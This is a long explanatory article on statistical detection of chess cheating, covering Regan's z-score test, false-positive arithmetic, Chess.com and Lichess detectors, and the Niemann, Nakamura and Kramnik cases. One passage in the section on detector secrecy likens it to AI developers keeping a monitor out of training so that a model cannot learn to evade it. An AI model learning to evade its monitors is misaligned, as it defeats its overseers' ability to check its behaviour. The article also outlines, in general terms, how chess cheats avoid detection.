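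Chess tournaments also provide many opportunities for rare events. Regan puts the number of player performances in FIDE's prize events at nearly 100,000 a year. If 100,000 honest performances all went through the full test, and the bell curve held exactly, these are the numbers of high scores to expect:

| Z-score | Frequency among honest performances | Expected number in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2.5 | 1 in 161 | 621 |
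| Above 3 | 1 in 741 | 135 |
| Above 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 3.2 |
| Above 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 1.1 |
| Above 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 |

The look-elsewhere effect means that the more places people look, the more likely they are to find something extreme by chance. Over the board, a threshold of 4.25 would implicate about one honest player every year, and a threshold of 5.00 about one every 35 years. Regan's 2013 estimate for 5.00 was longer, at 60 years, because he counted only about 1,000 performances a week, from The Week in Chess, an online collection of tournament games.

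Testing more players flags more innocent people, but it doesn't change the odds that a flagged player cheated. If one performance in 10,000 is by a cheat, a year's 100,000 performances would include ten by cheats and about three honest scores above 4, so the odds are still about 3 to 1. It is a mistake to quote the figure of 1 in 31,574 against one of the innocent people as though nobody else had played that year.

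People easily make this mistake because they notice unusual players first and test them afterwards. *Littlewood's Law* compares players to marbles of varying shininess. Someone who draws one marble blindly from a bag of 100 has a 1% chance of getting one at least 2.33 standard deviations shinier than average. The chance rises to 63% if they look at all 100 marbles and pick the shiniest.

Suppose one player in a 100-player tournament does much better than their rating predicted, with a z-score of 2.50. An honest player picked at random has a 1 in 161 chance of scoring at least that high, but the chance that at least one of 100 honest players will do so is 46%. Regan's advice in this case is to do "absolutely nothing". He says the same about a score of 3.10 for a player who caused a stir one weekend, since about one in every 1,000 honest performances is that good and a normal week has at least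 1,000 such performances. An honest professional who plays 150 tournaments over 25 years should expect one or two results that would each have less than a 1% chance in isolation.

When officials give the full test only to players with high screening scores, they should still judge each result against the number of players screened. They have looked at everyone and picked out the players most likely to score high by chance.

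The table also assumes that all ratings are accurate. As calculated earlier, being underrated by 200 points adds about 0.85 to an honest player's z-score over 200 moves. Such a player scores above 4 about once in 1,200 performances, and above 5 about once in 60,000. If a tenth of the 100,000 performances came from such players, they would produce about eight scores above 4, and everyone else would produce about three. Small rating errors can therefore cause more false alarms than chance does, and a stricter threshold protects against them less than the bell curve suggests.

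### Choosing the games after seeing them

Testing a single player in many ways makes a false positive more likely. Suppose an analyst calculates a z-score for each of an honest player's nine games in a tournament and reports only the highest. The chance that it exceeds 2.50 is about 1 in 18, compared with 1 in 161 for a single game. The tournament also contains 36 runs of two or more consecutive games, and each gives the analyst another chance to find a high score. Trying different engines, or starting the count at the move where the player's accuracy improved, adds further chances.

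The simplest protection is to choose the games and the method before seeing any scores. Regan's screening test does this within each game by using a fixed range of moves by default. An analyst who has already looked at several games can instead set a higher threshold for each one. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 1 in 161 across nine games, the threshold for a single game has to rise from 2.50 to about 3.2. The analyst can also test the suspicion on the player's future games, since those can't have influenced it.

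FIDE's rules don't require any of these precautions. The presumption of cheating can arise from a single game or from a series of games or tournaments, and officials aren't required to choose the series in advance. In the 2025 case that Chessdom reprints, one of the player's games, taken in isolation, scored 2.50 or higher on three of eight tests. The Fair Play Commission nevertheless said it could not pick out that game and ignore the other five tests, so it had no statistical evidence to offer.

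Analysts can easily make the same mistake with winning streaks, because they usually decide where a streak begins and ends after seeing the results. Experts FIDE consulted in a later dispute agreed that such streaks should be interpreted very carefully.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The high thresholds protect honest players, but most cheaters never reach them. In the example with 200 positions, a z-score of 5 requires 136 matches, or 68%. Lower scores still provide a lot of useful information, and officials can use them when the consequences of being wrong are small or when they have other evidence.

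Deciding which players an arbiter should watch requires the least evidence. A screening score of 65 occurs about once in 750 honest performances, so Regan expects one or two at a very large event such as the Chess Olympiad. He advises arbiters not to be alarmed by such a score, but suggests that they watch the player and nearby spectators more closely. Closer watching does little harm to an honest player, and if the arbiter sees a phone, that is much better evidence than the score.

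Regan thinks a screening score above 60 can justify further investigation if someone has complained about the player. If there is also evidence that did not come from an engine, officials may ask for the full test. A score above 70 by one of the tournament leaders can be enough for a full test even without a complaint.

A full-test score of 2.50 is weak evidence on its own but can be strong when combined with other evidence. If one over-the-board player in 10,000 cheats, a player who scores 2.50 or higher is still at least 62 times more likely to be honest than to have cheated. But suppose arbiters have found a phone hidden in the toilets, and the circumstances make it as likely as not that this player used it. A score of 2.50 or higher then raises the probability of guilt from 50% to about 99%, with odds of 161 to 1 if every such cheat scores that high and 80 to 1 if only half do.

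This calculation is valid only if the other evidence is independent of the moves. An opponent who complains because the player found too many strong moves is reacting to what the z-score already measures, so combining the two counts the moves twice. FIDE's rules treat a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating. But they also list chess experts' opinions among the evidence that can establish online cheating when the statistics are not sufficient on their own. If experts base their opinion mainly on how strong the moves were, a panel should be careful about adding it to a z-score of 2.50.

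Strong physical evidence can also be enough without statistics. In the 2025 case, the appeal chamber upheld the finding of guilt because arbiters had found a phone and the player had confessed. The Fair Play Commission argued that the lack of a high z-score did not exonerate the player, which is right, since the player may have used the phone for only a few moves.

When statistics are the only evidence, the score has to be extreme enough to outweigh the low base rate of cheating and the large number of players tested. Regan proposed his 5.00 threshold after a case in which one tournament produced a score well above it. Scores in every earlier case had been around 3 or somewhat higher. He suggested in *Littlewood's Law* that a world body could sanction players who score above an agreed threshold without formally finding that they had cheated. FIDE's rules go further by presuming that such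 players cheated. Regan has also resisted making full-test results available more quickly at tournaments, to prevent a "rush to judgment".

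## How online platforms screen accounts

Chess.com, the largest online chess platform, checks about 20 million games a day and closes more than 100,000 accounts a month, so software makes most of the decisions. FIDE, by contrast, judges suspected players one at a time. Chess.com also needs less proof than FIDE, which must be comfortably satisfied that a player cheated. The policy in *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* allows the company to close an account on suspicion alone.

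### From a report to a closure

A case on Chess.com usually starts with a report, which analyzes a player's level of play over a set of games. The site compiles many reports automatically. TarjeiJS, in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*, describes regular "checkpoint" reports on new accounts. Players can also press a button to report an opponent, which almost always triggers an automatic check of that opponent's games. According to the March *Fair Play Update* (2026), these complaints help identify thousands of the accounts closed each month, but the site's own checks find the vast majority of cheaters.

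The system checks more than 100 gameplay factors and closes an account without human review if their combination is extremely improbable. About 85% of closures happened this way in early 2025. *Titled Review Process Explained* (Korley, 2025) gives the share as 90%.

Blatant cheating is easy to detect even on a new account with no reliable rating. Suppose a newcomer matches the engine on 270 of 300 moves, or about ten games. An honest amateur might match it on 135, which gives a z-score above 15 before any correction for dependent moves. The z-score is still above 10 when the newcomer is compared with an elite player, who would match on about 183. Half of the accounts that Chess.com closed in mid-2025 had played no more than 52 games, and nearly 40% were at most two weeks old.

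Analysts review the less clear cases, but they can't spend long on most of them. Chess.com closed about 314,000 accounts in the first quarter of 2025. If analysts decided 15% of those closures, they made about 47,000 decisions. Chess.com also reviewed about 28,000 appeals. Even if all 30 or so members of the Fair Play team had done nothing else, each would have had to handle about 40 cases per working day.

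When the site closes an account, it awards the player's unfinished games to the opponents. It also refunds rating points, which totaled 46 million in June 2026 according to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). The division that investigates cases also judges appeals.

### Public signals and secret rules

Chess.com says it combines the level of play with behavioural evidence and account data. It does not publish the full list of factors, their weights, or how improbable a performance must be before the system closes an account. Even its 72-page 2022 report on grandmaster Hans Niemann described the inputs only vaguely. The accuracy score that users see after a game is a guide for newcomers, and the company warns against treating it as a test for cheating.

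The general kinds of evidence are well known and include move quality, time per move and sudden changes in strength. Regan's test is also based on move quality. Time per move can help because an honest player usually recaptures a piece at once but thinks longer about a hard choice, while someone who consults an engine every time may take the same few seconds for both. A sudden change in strength may mean that a player has started using an engine or that someone else is using the account.

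A website can also record when a player switches to another tab or window. But honest players switch windows to answer messages, and someone cheating with a phone doesn't need to switch windows at all. Chess.com says it can detect engines, plugins and browser extensions, but doesn't explain how.

Several weak signals can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose that one honest player in 1,000 is as accurate as the suspect, and one in 100 has move times as even as the suspect's. If the two traits are unrelated, only one honest player in 100,000 has both. But a run of forced moves makes an honest player both accurate and evenly paced. If one in 20 of the honest players who are that accurate also has such even move times, one honest player in 20,000 has both, and a system that assumed independence would raise five times as many false alarms as expected. Outsiders can't check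 how Chess.com accounts for connections among its factors.

The Harvard statistician Natesh Pillai reviewed Chess.com's cheat-detection algorithms in 2016, and the US chess federation endorsed them in 2020 after its own statistical experts examined them. Chess.com has also shown the system to dozens of titled players, and those whose praise it publishes signed non-disclosure agreements. These reviews do not cover later changes, such as the new rules for automatic account closure that the October *Fair Play Update* (2025) describes.

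### What the monthly figures measure

Chess.com publishes figures on reports and closures, including those of titled players, who hold a title such as grandmaster:

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Accounts closed | Titled players among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | over 1.2 million | 152,000 | 11 |
| February | 790,000 | 130,000 | 11 |
| March | – | 130,000 | 18 |
| May | 1,137,272 | 163,856 | 20 |
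| June | 1,043,289 | 148,623 | 18 |

The January *Fair Play Update* (2026) puts that month's closures at 0.52% of active users, up from 0.48% in December. The May figures come from *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*. *The Board Report* (2026) gives 412,200 closures for the first quarter, 12% more than in the previous quarter.

These percentages don't measure the rate of cheating, because they leave out cheaters the site didn't catch and include some players who never used an engine. Chess.com also closes accounts for sandbagging, which means losing on purpose to face weaker opponents. One person can also have several accounts closed.

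The totals also depend on how thoroughly the site checks for cheating. Reports fell in February because the company had refined how it generates them. The June *Fair Play Update* (2025) attributes a rise in closures partly to faster reviews and to checks of old games with newer methods. Rozovsky (2025) explains in *Fair Play Update* that the site closed slightly more accounts in August 2025 after it focused on people who cheat soon after joining.

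Chess.com has estimated the rate of cheating separately for Titled Tuesday, its weekly prize tournament for titled players. Its analysts counted the players who did much better than expected, then subtracted the number who should do so by chance. If 20 such players are expected by chance and 25 appear, the surplus suggests that about five cheated, but doesn't identify them. TarjeiJS reports in *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* that the estimate was almost always below 2%. In the year to March 2024, the company closed the accounts of 1.1% of participants.

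The same study found that results are a poor guide to who cheated. Chess.com closed the accounts of 3.6% of the 674 players who overperformed at least once, or about 24, and 0.7% of the 3,666 who never did, or about 26. About half of the players it caught had therefore never overperformed, and a surplus calculated from results would miss them. In *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*, Regan writes that he broadly agrees with the findings of an earlier Chess.com study of Titled Tuesday and has reproduced them with his own methods. That gives some outside support to the company's view of how common cheating is, but it does not test individual closures.

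The number of closures doesn't show how many were mistaken, and the published figure on appeals gives only a hint. Chess.com granted 0.2% of the 28,000 appeals it reviewed in the first quarter of 2025, which is about 56, or one for every 5,600 closures. This would be the error rate only if every innocent player appealed and won, but there was only about one appeal for every eleven closures. Some innocent players probably leave or open a new account instead, and those who appeal have trouble rebutting evidence they can't see. The published figures don't rule out an error rate of 1%, which would mean that 3,140 innocent players had their accounts closed and fewer than one in 50 of them won an appeal.

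Even a strict test can wrongly flag many honest players on a site this large. The January figures imply about 29 million active users. If nearly all were honest and the site tested each user once with a z-score threshold of 4, about 925 honest players would fail by chance, equal to 0.6% of that month's closures. Ten independent tests per user would raise that figure to about 6% of closures. With a threshold of 5, one test per user would flag only about eight honest players. Chess.com says it chose its false-positive rate deliberately, because a much higher threshold would let tens of thousands of cheaters continue, but it doesn't publish the rate.

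### Titled players and prize events

Titled players get closer review because their honest play is already strong. An engine changes their moves less than a beginner's, so an excellent game is weaker evidence of cheating. A wrong verdict can also do more damage. *Fair Play Titled Player Closure Process* explains that since July 2024, Chess.com has publicly marked the accounts of titled players who cheat in prize events or cheat again on a second-chance account. The site keeps closures private for players under 18.

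A committee of eight analysts handles these cases. In the most prominent ones, assigned members present the strongest arguments for and against closing the account, and the discussion takes 30 to 60 minutes. The analysts then vote "conclusive cheating", "inconclusive" or "no concern", and the account stays open unless they all vote "conclusive cheating".

Requiring unanimity protects innocent players but also lets some cheats escape. If each of eight analysts had a 90% chance of finding the evidence against a real cheat conclusive, and they decided independently, all eight would agree only 43% of the time. The analysts share the same data and discuss the top cases, so they will agree more often than that. This also makes eight votes against a player much weaker evidence of cheating than eight independent judgments would be.

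Prize events also give players a financial reason to cheat. Titled Tuesday's prize fund nearly tripled to $10,000 in 2026. Since September 2025, Chess.com has required participants in its prize events to use Proctor, a program that records them with two cameras and a microphone and shows staff their screens and running applications. According to Korley (2025), in *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events*, staff previously used Zoom to watch only part of the field. They often chose players who were doing unusually well, so players could be interrupted during a great tournament. Chess.com can now monitor all 400-plus players in each Titled Tuesday.

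Proctor provides evidence that doesn't depend on the moves. By December 2025 it had led to six account closures, mostly for impersonation or for getting advice from someone nearby. In all six, the video showed the violation clearly enough that staff didn't need statistics. Human help can be especially hard to detect from moves alone, because a strong friend's suggestions look like human chess.

Korley reports that closures in prize events fell by half after Proctor became mandatory, and that seven of the remaining cases came from events that did not use it. Staff had seen one case of engine use on Proctor since June, before the full rollout. All but a couple of the 16 titled closures in the November *Fair Play Update* (2025) came from ordinary games. These figures are good evidence that Proctor deters cheating, but they do not measure the effect directly. Closures in ordinary games rose partly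 because staff had more time to review them, and the count for prize events leaves out anyone who fooled the cameras.

Monitoring can also penalize honest players for technical faults. Players have complained of lag, and in early 2026 the grandmasters Fabiano Caruana and Raunak Sadhwani publicly objected to receiving no points for tournament rounds they missed. According to *State of Chess*, Chess.com said there had been few such cases, but changed its rules so that disconnected players are paired in the next round.

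### Lichess's open detectors

Lichess, a non-profit platform, publishes the code of its two cheating detectors, Irwin and Kaladin. Irwin first has Stockfish analyse a player's games and record the lines it ranks highest. A neural network then uses this analysis, together with data such as move times, to score each game from 0 to 100 for signs of cheating. Kaladin uses convolutional neural networks to analyse "insights", which are statistics Lichess compiles about a player's games, such as average centipawn loss. According to a user in the forum thread *How Do Lichess Detect Cheater?*, Irwin looks for play typical of engines, while Kaladin looks for play that is unusual for the player.

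Regan's model predicts the moves of honest players and needs no examples of cheating. Irwin and Kaladin learn from accounts that Lichess has labelled as cheating or honest, so they can pick up patterns that nobody wrote into a formula, but also mistakes in the labels. If moderators wrongly ban several players who move quickly and attack well, the next version may treat that style as a sign of cheating. The notes published with *irwin*, an earlier version of the code, describe a program that retrained itself about every 24 hours.

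A machine-learning specialist raised this objection on the Lichess forum after studying the code. The critic looked at games from bans with relatively low scores, thought the players seemed innocent, and estimated that at least 1–2% of bans were wrong. The critic had no independent record of who had cheated. The Lichess team disputes the estimate in a reply reprinted in *Analysis of Lichess' cheating detection with Machine Learning (ML)*. The team says it has taken measures against such feedback but doesn't describe them.

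The team also says its models mainly inform decisions that take other factors into account. Irwin's notes describe a program that marks cheaters and helps moderators assess suspects. Human review can catch some of the model's errors, but a moderator who sees a high score first may read ambiguous moves as suspicious.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Keeping a detector secret prevents cheats from practising against it. A cheat with a copy could test different ways of using an engine and choose one that the detector doesn't flag. AI developers who keep a monitor out of training have the same concern, that the model could learn to evade it. The Lichess critic's work suggests that cheats could make a copy of a detector. The critic used the public code, published games and visible account closures to train one that reportedly agreed with 99% of Lichess's bans, but withheld the details to avoid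 helping cheats.

How much a cheat gains from knowing a detection method depends on the signal it uses. FIDE's threshold is public, but a player who stays below it by copying fewer engine moves loses some of the advantage of cheating. A cheat who learns that a site monitors window switches can use a phone instead and keep the full advantage, and one who knows that it checks move times can vary the delays. Secrecy is therefore more useful for behavioural signals than for move quality.

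Secrecy keeps outsiders from finding the system's mistakes. A banned Chess.com player doesn't know which factors mattered, whereas Lichess's critic could at least identify a plausible source of error and get an answer about it. But open code isn't enough to determine the error rate, which also depends on the trained network, the threshold and the players.

Chess.com could publish an error rate without revealing its signals. For example, an outside statistician could run the automatic closure rules on games played under Proctor and count how many players they flag. Nearly everyone who plays under Proctor should be honest, so most flags would be false positives. The result would not apply directly to beginners, whose games and habits differ, but it would be much more informative than the number of successful appeals.

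Measuring a detector's power requires games in which someone is known to have cheated. The Lichess critic proposed asking volunteers to use an engine in randomly chosen games and mark the moves where they did. Their opponents would get back any rating points they lost. Volunteers may not cheat the way people trying to avoid a ban do, but the site would know which games, and perhaps which moves, its detectors had missed.

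## Disputed accusations and what they show about false positives

Some people have accused two grandmasters, Hans Niemann and Hikaru Nakamura, of cheating on the basis of their games, while others have concluded from the games that nothing was wrong. Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides examined different games and compared them with different baselines.

### Niemann's online and in-person games

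In September 2022 Hans Niemann, then 19, beat Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, at a tournament in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day, which many people took as an accusation of cheating. On 6 September Niemann admitted that he had cheated online with electronic devices at 12 and 16. According to Michigan Public's *Hans Niemann is accused of cheating in more than 100 chess games* (2022), he said he had cheated for prize money only at 12 and had never cheated while streaming his games.

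Chess.com published its report on Niemann on 4 October. As Doggers writes in *Chess.com*, the company alleged that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, including games in several events with prize money. It also said that he was already 17 during some of these games, and that he had been streaming. If the report is right, Niemann's public account was wrong about his age, the prize money and the streaming.

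Chess.com was much more cautious about Niemann's over-the-board chess. It called him the fastest-rising top player in modern classical chess but found no clear evidence that he had cheated in person. Washington Examiner's *Chess website finds Hans Niemann likely cheated ‘much more’* (2022) also quotes the company as saying that concrete statistical evidence was lacking. Regan examined Niemann's in-person games from the previous two years and also found no evidence of cheating.

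Chess.com's conclusion that Niemann had probably cheated in over 100 games and a leading expert's report that he found no evidence of cheating could both be true. Chess.com's allegations covered games up to 2020, about when the two-year period that Regan examined began. Chess.com could also combine the moves with account data, while Regan's test uses only the moves. Calling cheating "likely", as the company did, also requires much weaker evidence than a z-score of 5.

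Online cheating makes cheating in person more plausible, but doesn't prove it. Suppose online cheats are 100 times as likely as other players to cheat over the board, with one in 100 doing so compared with one in 10,000 other players. A z-score of 4 would give odds of about 320 to 1 that an online cheat had also cheated in person, compared with 3 to 1 for an ordinary player. Without a high score or other evidence, the online cheat would still be 99% likely to be honest in person.

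Because Niemann rose rapidly, his rating may have lagged behind his strength, which would have raised his z-score. Regan's finding of a normal score is therefore fairly good evidence against heavy engine use. It is weaker evidence against help on a few moves, or against steady cheating over many years, which would have inflated the rating used for comparison.

In October 2022 Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com, Nakamura and others for at least $100 million, alleging defamation and a conspiracy to exclude him from chess. A federal judge dismissed the antitrust claims in June 2023 and declined to hear the rest, including the defamation claim. The parties settled that August. Chess.com reopened Niemann's account but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in their game. No court decided whether Niemann had cheated or been defamed.

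### Nakamura's 46 games

Three months after the settlement, Nakamura himself came under suspicion. He had won 45 games and drawn one on Chess.com, with three minutes per player, in a run that ended on 17 November 2023. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, wrote that Nakamura had produced many improbable results. *Fast Algorithm for Calculating Probability of Chess Winning Streaks* (Diao, 2025) quotes Kramnik as saying that mathematicians had put some of the probabilities "way below one percent".

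Kramnik also presented a table that gave Nakamura a performance rating of 3627 for the run, well above his actual rating of about 3300. A performance rating is the rating at which a player's result would be the expected one, and it is very unstable when the score is nearly perfect. Under the Elo formula, 45.5 points out of 46 implies a player 784 points stronger than the opposition. If one of the wins had been a loss, the figure would drop to 589.

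Streaks also exaggerate performance because they leave out the games that ended them. If Nakamura had lost the game before the run and the game after it, his score over all 48 games would imply a rating advantage of 504 points. By Kramnik's own figures, Nakamura's rating was already about 367 points higher than his opponents' average.

Rosenthal (2025), in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, studied the run as part of Nakamura's whole record on Chess.com. Chess.com's chief executive asked Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, to do the work, and the company supplied the data but did not pay him. The record contains 57,421 games from January 2014 to July 2024, in which Nakamura's rating averaged 400 points higher than his opponent's. He once won 116 games in a row in one day, against opponents with an average rating of 1526.

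Rosenthal uses coins to explain why the size of the record matters. The chance of 12 heads in 12 tosses is 1 in 4,096. But 10,000 tosses contain 833 separate blocks of 12, and the chance that at least one block is all heads is

1 − (1 − 1/4,096)^833 = 18.4%.

The true chance of 12 heads in a row is higher, because a streak can start in the middle of a block. When Rosenthal repeatedly simulated the 10,000 tosses, about 70% of the simulations contained such a streak.

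The same calculation works for chess, with the ratings supplying the probabilities. Rosenthal fitted one curve that predicts a player's expected score from the rating difference and another that predicts the chance of a draw. Using these curves, he calculated that Nakamura had a 1 in 521 chance of scoring at least 45.5 in those particular 46 games. The full record contains 1,248 separate blocks of 46 games. If Nakamura had the same chance in each block, the probability of at least one such result would be

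1 − (1 − 1/521)^1,248 = 91%.

His opponents were weaker in some blocks than in others, so this is only a rough estimate. Rosenthal therefore simulated the whole record 10,000 times, using the actual ratings and colours in each game. He defined a streak as a series of games with no losses and at most one draw. Nakamura's least probable streak, 40.5 out of 41 in March 2020, had a probability of 1 in 6,943. 45% of the simulations produced a streak at least that improbable. The streak that Kramnik questioned was only the eleventh least probable.

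Kramnik objected that Rosenthal had mixed games played at different speeds, and that any cheating by Nakamura would have distorted the curves. Rosenthal repeated the analysis with only the three-minute games, then fitted the curves again without Nakamura's games:

| Games used | Probability of the 46-game result | Rank among Nakamura's least probable streaks | Simulations in which the streak of that rank was at least as improbable |
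|---|---|---|---|
| All 57,421 | 1 in 521 | 11th | 26% |
| 35,449 three-minute games | 1 in 231 | 6th | 95% |
| The same games, with curves fitted to other players | 1 in 192 | 6th | 98% |

Neither change made the streak look more suspicious. Kramnik also asked why Carlsen had far fewer long streaks. Rosenthal points out that Carlsen had played only 5,104 games on the site, with an average advantage of 242 rating points.

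Diao confirms with an exact formula that long streaks are normal in records of this size. If a player's chance of winning varies evenly between 70% and 100% from game to game, the probability of at least 53 straight wins somewhere in 30,000 games is 56%. If the range is 85% to 100%, the probability of 100 straight wins is about 60%. The formula assumes that games are independent. If winning one game made a player more likely to win the next, long streaks would be even more common.

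These results rule out the streaks as evidence against Nakamura, but they don't show that he never cheated. Rosenthal takes the ratings as given, and a player who cheated in every game would have a high rating that made long streaks look normal. A player who cheated in every other game might have no long streaks. The moves themselves are better evidence of whether he cheated. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), Chess.com generated nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. Regan found no evidence of cheating in his Titled Tuesday games.

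### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy is to mistake the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent for the probability that they are innocent given the evidence. Nearly all professional basketball players practise hard, but very few people who practise hard play professionally. Similarly, a 1 in 521 chance that an honest Nakamura would score 45.5 does not mean there is only a 1 in 521 chance that he was honest.

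In *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024) accuse Kramnik of this fallacy and compare his argument with the case of Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two children. The prosecution said the chance of two natural deaths was 1 in 73 million. That figure was calculated as if the deaths were independent, but even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. The jury also needed to consider how rare it is for a mother to murder two children.

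Maharaj and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to Nakamura's streak. They take the base rate of cheating from a remark by the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, and assume 10,000 honest players for every cheat. From the rating difference they give Nakamura an 89.16% chance of winning each game, so the probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is

46 × 0.8916^45 × 0.1084 = 0.0286, or about 1 in 35.

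They then assume that a cheat would certainly produce the streak. The odds that Nakamura was honest are therefore 10,000 × 0.0286 = 286 to 1, a probability of 99.65%. With 500 honest players for every cheat, the probability falls to 93.5%.

The base rate of cheating is the most doubtful assumption. In the headline that Maharaj and colleagues reproduce, Anand says "1 in 10,000" and then mentions millions of games, so he may have meant games rather than players. Regan estimates that one in 50 online players cheats, a rate 200 times higher.

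The figure of 1 in 35 is also too high. The calculation treats Elo's expected score, which includes draws, as the chance of winning. It also counts 45 wins and a loss as if that were as good as 45 wins and a draw. Rosenthal models draws separately, which is the main reason his probabilities are so much lower. The estimate for Nakamura changes dramatically with these two inputs:

| Honest players per cheat | Streak probability 1 in 35 | 1 in 231 | 1 in 521 |
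|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 97.7% | 95.0% |
| 500 | 93.5% | 68% | 49% |
| 49 (Regan's estimate) | 58% | 17% | 9% |

The table shows that the 99.6% result is not robust across plausible base rates, although *Chess Signatures of Play* says it is. The assumption that a cheat would certainly produce the streak lowers the odds that Nakamura was honest. If only one cheat in ten would have produced it, those odds would be ten times higher in every cell.

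The low percentages in the table come from treating the 46 games as the only ones Nakamura had played. Nakamura had objected that Kramnik picked them from more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues reject this objection by appealing to the likelihood principle, which holds that the reason someone stopped collecting data doesn't affect what the data show. But Kramnik selected a remarkable stretch from a much longer record, which is different from stopping after 46 games. A correct analysis has to include the games he left out.

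Including them makes the case for Nakamura much stronger. By the rough estimate above, an honest player with his record had about a 91% chance of having at least one such streak. A cheat's chance can't be higher than 100%, so finding a streak barely changes the odds that he cheated. Even if one player in 50 cheats, the probability that Nakamura was honest stays at about 98%. Maharaj and colleagues were right about the fallacy, but their calculation is a weak defence of Nakamura because it leaves out his best argument, which is that an honest player with his record would probably have such a streak.

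### FIDE's decision on Kramnik

Kramnik later raised suspicions about many other players, and in November 2025 FIDE's Management Board filed a complaint against him. The Fair Play Commission filed its own in December. FIDE's decision of 3 July 2026, *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik*, covers both complaints.

The board accused Kramnik of a sustained public campaign since September 2023. He had called Titled Tuesday "Cheating Tuesdays" and published a list of twelve top players under a similar heading. The complaint focused on his posts about two grandmasters, David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky. The Fair Play Commission also said that he had targeted children as young as ten. Navara told FIDE that the accusations had caused panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Friends of Naroditsky, who died in October 2025 at 29, said he had become obsessed with proving his innocence. The commission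 mentioned his death only as context and did not say that Kramnik had caused it.

The commission had asked outside experts to assess Kramnik's statistics. Regan, David Smerdon and Jeff Sonas objected to his use of accuracy scores and performance ratings. Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to the 50 best blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks were consistent with normal variation.

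Kramnik denied accusing anyone. He said that his posts contained accurate statistics and requests for investigation, and that he was not responsible for how others interpreted them. He also said that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his offer of data for independent review, and that Naroditsky and others had repeatedly insulted him. He argued that the experts had misunderstood his method, which looked for "overperforming streaks", not winning streaks. He refused to answer the commission's questions because he thought it had no jurisdiction.

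The three members of the ethics chamber unanimously found Kramnik guilty of cyberbullying and of failing to act as a role model. A majority also found him guilty of six other charges, including psychological abuse, unjustified accusations and failure to cooperate. The chamber cleared him of three more. It banned him from FIDE chess for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service for the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000.

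One majority finding concerned Article 11.7(f) of FIDE's disciplinary code, which prohibits "reckless or manifestly unfounded" accusations of cheating. The majority held that a person can accuse someone of cheating without saying so outright, for example by repeatedly naming players next to suspicious statistics and inviting readers to draw conclusions. The accuser needs objective grounds for suspecting the particular player, so general concern about online cheating is not enough.

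The chamber did not accept the experts' report as proof that Kramnik's method was unreliable, because he had never fully disclosed the method. The majority still found him reckless, because he had relied on a method that nobody had validated when he published suspicions about named players. They said his analysis might have justified a private inquiry, but not public accusations.

The chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed. He argued that publishing statistics is not an accusation, and cited FIDE's decision to fine Carlsen for withdrawing from the 2022 tournament but clear him of making an unfounded accusation against Niemann. He also thought Kramnik had acceptable grounds for suspicion, because the experts had not refuted his method and other top players had complained about cheating in Titled Tuesday. The majority's reasoning is stronger on this point. An undisclosed method is hard to refute,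 so the lack of a refutation should not count in its favour. Most of the players' complaints concerned the event as a whole, though one did name Naroditsky.

Kramnik appealed within a week and alleged repeated procedural violations, as Алешин (2026) reports in *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*. The Court of Arbitration for Sport scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). Kramnik has also sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

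### Safeguards for the accused

Nakamura's case shows how much it matters to choose the games in advance. A 1% threshold applied to all 1,248 of his 46-game blocks would flag about 12 by chance. But if Kramnik had announced his test before the 46 games began, 1 in 521 would have fairly measured how surprising the result was.

To monitor a player continuously, officials can use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that they can check at any time while keeping a fixed limit on false alarms. *Chess Signatures of Play* describes a test of this kind that raised no alarms in 400 simulated runs of 46 games each by a player of Nakamura's strength. With 400 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.75%. The simulated player was honest by design, so the result is not evidence of whether the real Nakamura was.

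Both sides also need the complete record, including the ordinary games around a remarkable one, and that record must not change during the case. The FIDE chamber set aside evidence that did not meet its standard of reliability. It also criticised the Management Board for relying on links to web pages, and wanted copies in the case file because a page can change or disappear before an appeal.

Confidential inquiries limit the damage when a suspicion turns out to be wrong, because clearing a player later does not undo months of public suspicion. The chamber noted that nobody responsible for the other detection systems uses them to publish data about named individuals. But a confidential process also has to respond to the people who use it, since someone who never gets an answer has more reason to go public. The chamber acknowledged that Kramnik had offered to cooperate with FIDE and that nothing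 had come of it.

An accused player should be able to reply before anyone announces a conclusion, and needs to know the method to do so. Criticism can be useful even when the critic is wrong about the main question. Kramnik's objections led Rosenthal to separate the time controls and refit the curves, which made the conclusion more convincing. Chess.com's report on Niemann described its method too vaguely for him to test the figure of 100 games in the same way.

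## Detecting occasional engine help

Regan's test adds up evidence over all of a player's moves, so it works best against people who use an engine often. A more careful cheat plays most moves unaided and consults the engine only at moments that may decide the game. The science magazine Nautilus calls this "selective cheating" and notes that an excellent player may need help at only one or two points in a game, because the best move is often fairly obvious to them. They may also play a few slightly inferior moves to mislead anyone who checks the game.

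People are poor at spotting engine help by eye. David Smerdon, one of the experts FIDE consulted about Kramnik, asked a large group to judge whether players had cheated. *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* reports that they did no better than chance on average. Those who had played chess for more than ten years were right 58% of the time, and the grandmaster Fabiano Caruana got three out of seven right.

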